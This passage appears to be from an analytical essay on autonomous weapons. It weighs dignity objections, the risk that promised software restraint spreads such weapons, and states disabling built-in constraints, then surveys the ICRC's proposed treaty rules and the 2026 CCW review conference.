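Some critics would still reject an autonomous weapon even if it made half as many wrongful attacks as soldiers did, because they think that even lawful killing by a machine violates human dignity. An ICRC expert said that weapons aimed at people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations", according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the heads of the UN and the ICRC called the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line".

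This objection is about the victim, whereas the right-reasons argument was about the killer's motives. It holds that even a soldier who may lawfully be killed has a claim to have a human being decide whether to kill him. A refusal function does not satisfy that claim. The weapon may have held fire on ten other people, but it attacked this soldier because his outline matched a pattern.

One reply is that dying by mistake is no more dignified when a person makes the mistake. Civilians in a town under attack would probably choose the weapon that made half as many errors. The dignity objection is stronger for enemy soldiers, whom either weapon could lawfully kill, but banning the machine for their sake would mean accepting some extra civilian deaths.

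It is also unclear which weapons the dignity objection covers. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people but allow some that target tanks. Tanks have crews, however, and a missile that responds to the shape of the hull does so regardless of who is inside. If dignity were the only reason for the ban, the ban should cover both kinds of weapon.

The law gives a better reason than dignity for treating attacks on people differently from attacks on equipment. A tank is nearly always a lawful target, while a soldier stops being one when he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of violations. The paper mentions the ban on "no quarter", which forbids fighting on the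 basis that there will be no survivors. Reliable recognition of surrender would reduce that risk, so this part of the ICRC's case, unlike the appeal to dignity, depends on technology. None of the recognition research described earlier measured how often a weapon would miss a surrender.

### Whether the promise of restraint spreads the weapons

A government that wants autonomous weapons could tell voters that ethical software will keep the weapons under control. The weapons might then arrive before the software works. Even if the software did work, armies might attack more often because each attack seemed cleaner and put none of their own soldiers at risk.

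In a hypothetical example, an army carries out 1,000 attacks with soldiers, and 20 of them (2%) are wrongful. Autonomous weapons halve the error rate to 1%, but the army now carries out 3,000 attacks, so 30 are wrongful. Arkin's comparison would favour the machines because it counts errors per attack, even though more people have died by mistake.

There is some evidence that governments use the promise this way. At a September 2026 meeting to prepare for treaty talks, Russia said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions on autonomous weapons. It added that the weapons had "big advantages" that could significantly reduce harm, according to an automatic transcript of the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia cited no weapon or test in that part of its statement. Two months earlier, Russian drones that were probably autonomous had killed three civilians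 at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia.

On the other hand, armies have adopted autonomy without waiting for ethical software. In Ukraine, they did so far more because of jamming than because of any promise of restraint. If the weapons will be deployed anyway, leaving out restraint would only make them worse. Arkin has also supported a moratorium on deployment until the technology meets international standards, which is a consistent position. A moratorium would stop a government from fielding the weapon now because it expects the software later, but it would not prevent the extra attacks.

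### Switching the restraint off

A state that owns a weapon with Arkin's governor can turn off its constraints by changing the flags that activate them. It could do so while losing a war, when civilians most need the protection. Others might do the same. The ICRC warns that states and armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse autonomous weapons designed to attack people.

States can also order soldiers to commit crimes, but many people then have to cooperate, and any of them may refuse or disclose the order. Removing a weapon's constraints through a software update requires the cooperation of only a few engineers. Two-key permission and a permanent log would make it harder for one officer to do this secretly, but they would not stop a government that controlled both keys and the log.

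Defenders of built-in restraint can answer that a ban has the same weakness. A drone that needs an operator to choose its target may differ only in its software from one that chooses for itself, so a state could switch its drones to full autonomy as easily as it could switch off a hospital detector. This reply is fair and makes physical limits more attractive, because changing the software doesn't remove them. An interceptor with fuel for five kilometres can't attack people in a city fifty kilometres away.

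### The same check on a strike that a person ordered

All three objections are much weaker when a person chooses the target and the machine can only call off the attack, as in the minimal design.

| Objection | Autonomous weapon that can refuse | Human-ordered strike that the weapon can abort |
|---|---|---|
| Killing by machine violates dignity | Applies to each person the weapon selects | Does not apply, because a person decided on the attack |
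| The promise of restraint spreads the weapons | It may win support for letting machines choose targets | It may make commanders readier to strike, but machines still choose no targets |
| A state can switch the restraint off | This leaves a machine that chooses targets with less to stop it | This leaves an ordinary missile |

The responsibility gap is narrower as well, since a person ordered the strike. The remaining problems are that commanders may rely too much on the check and that false aborts cause harm. Armies can measure both and use the weapon without the check if the results are bad.

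A ban on autonomous weapons would not rule out this design. Under the ICRC's definition, a weapon is not autonomous merely because it navigates by itself or locks on to a target chosen beforehand.

If an autonomous drone is good at detecting hospitals, an army can put its detector in a missile that a person aims and get much of the benefit without letting a machine choose the target. To justify using an autonomous drone, the army needs a reason besides restraint, such as a jammed radio link or incoming missiles that arrive too fast for a human to respond.

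Even then, if an army could feasibly use another weapon that lets a person step in and reduce civilian harm, the rules on precautions may require it to use that weapon. The ICRC considered whether users can meet their duty to take precautions by relying on technical features, from self-deactivation to anything engineers develop later, and concluded that such a feature is not enough in itself.

A refusal function can still help an army comply with the law. On the ICRC's reading, whoever activates an autonomous weapon must make sure that every strike it might carry out, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. A function that reliably blocked attacks on hospitals would prevent some unlawful strikes. However, tests would have to measure how reliable it was, and the commander would still have to guard against unlawful strikes on other civilian targets, such as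 schools, markets and buses.

### What the Red Cross wants

The ICRC does not seek to ban every autonomous weapon. It wants a treaty that prohibits two kinds: weapons whose behaviour and effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and weapons designed or used to target people directly. All others would face limits:

- They could attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars, warships and missiles.
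- They could operate only for a limited time, in a limited area, and with a limited number of attacks.
- Armies could use them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.
- People would have to be able to supervise them, intervene and deactivate them as far as feasible. Where that is not feasible, the weapon would need a way to destroy or disable itself.

The restriction to targets that are military by nature addresses the problem of objects whose status changes. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. A weapon released while the bus is carrying soldiers might find it after the passengers have returned. The bus would look the same both times, and no emblem would mark the change.

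Under these rules, an officer could not send an autonomous weapon to hunt trucks in a ten-kilometre square that contained a town, however well the weapon detected hospitals. The restriction doesn't depend on anyone's claims about the software, which is an advantage because there is little evidence about such software today. The disadvantage is that an army with a well-tested weapon and no other way to stop the trucks would be unable to stop them.

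The ICRC held to this position through the autumn of 2026. On 24 November its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, addressed the UN Security Council under the heading that no weapon should put hostilities "beyond the limits of human control". On 3 December its Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog published a call for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that attack people.

### The November 2026 conference

States have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, including one on blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

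A group of government experts spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement and adopted them on 4 September 2026. According to a UN transcript, the group's chair said the elements cover a description of the weapons, the application of existing law, human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life, and accountability. In the same transcript, Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. According to another UN transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that the wording on human control created no new legal standard.

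The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. It gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument and put off deciding whether it will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing law was enough. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

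In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a newsletter article critical of the outcome, Løvold (2026) reports that the wording was weakened overnight. At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, both phrases had been removed.

Switzerland, which presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The ICRC's description is more accurate, because the experts already had a mandate to work on elements of an instrument, and any state can still prevent the next text from becoming law.

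### Built-in constraints in the draft rules

The drafts include only simple built-in constraints. The expert group's working draft, the *Rolling Text* (2025) of 18 December, would have required that people can deactivate an autonomous weapon in time, that the weapon can destroy or disable itself, or both. It also called for limits on targets, duration, area and number of attacks, and would have barred the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention. The July 2026 draft added testing in realistic and variable conditions, but according to the ICRC it no longer limited targets to those that are military by nature and did not ban targeting people.

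These constraints are all operational morality. The ICRC's own list of proposed rules does not require a weapon to recognise a red cross or a surrender either, and there are practical reasons to leave that requirement out. An inspector can test a timer in an afternoon, but a duty to recognise surrender would lead to arguments about how often the weapon may fail. A state could also cite its detector to argue that it should be exempt from the ban on targeting people.

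Earlier treaties differ on whether built-in limits can make a weapon acceptable. In 1996 states restricted landmines with rules on fencing, monitoring and how long the mines could stay active. Most states soon decided that these rules were not enough for mines set off by a person, and in 1997 they agreed to ban them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, by contrast, exempts some weapons from its ban because of how they are built. According to the ICRC, these must contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each designed to engage a single target object and fitted with electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation. States therefore accepted built-in limits for a weapon aimed at vehicles but not for one triggered by people, and the ICRC now wants roughly the same distinction for autonomous weapons.

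A missile that a person aims but that turns away from a hospital isn't an autonomous weapon, so the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons don't cover it. Neither Russia nor the United States can use those talks to block a requirement that missiles turn away from hospitals, and a defence ministry could write that requirement into its next missile contract.
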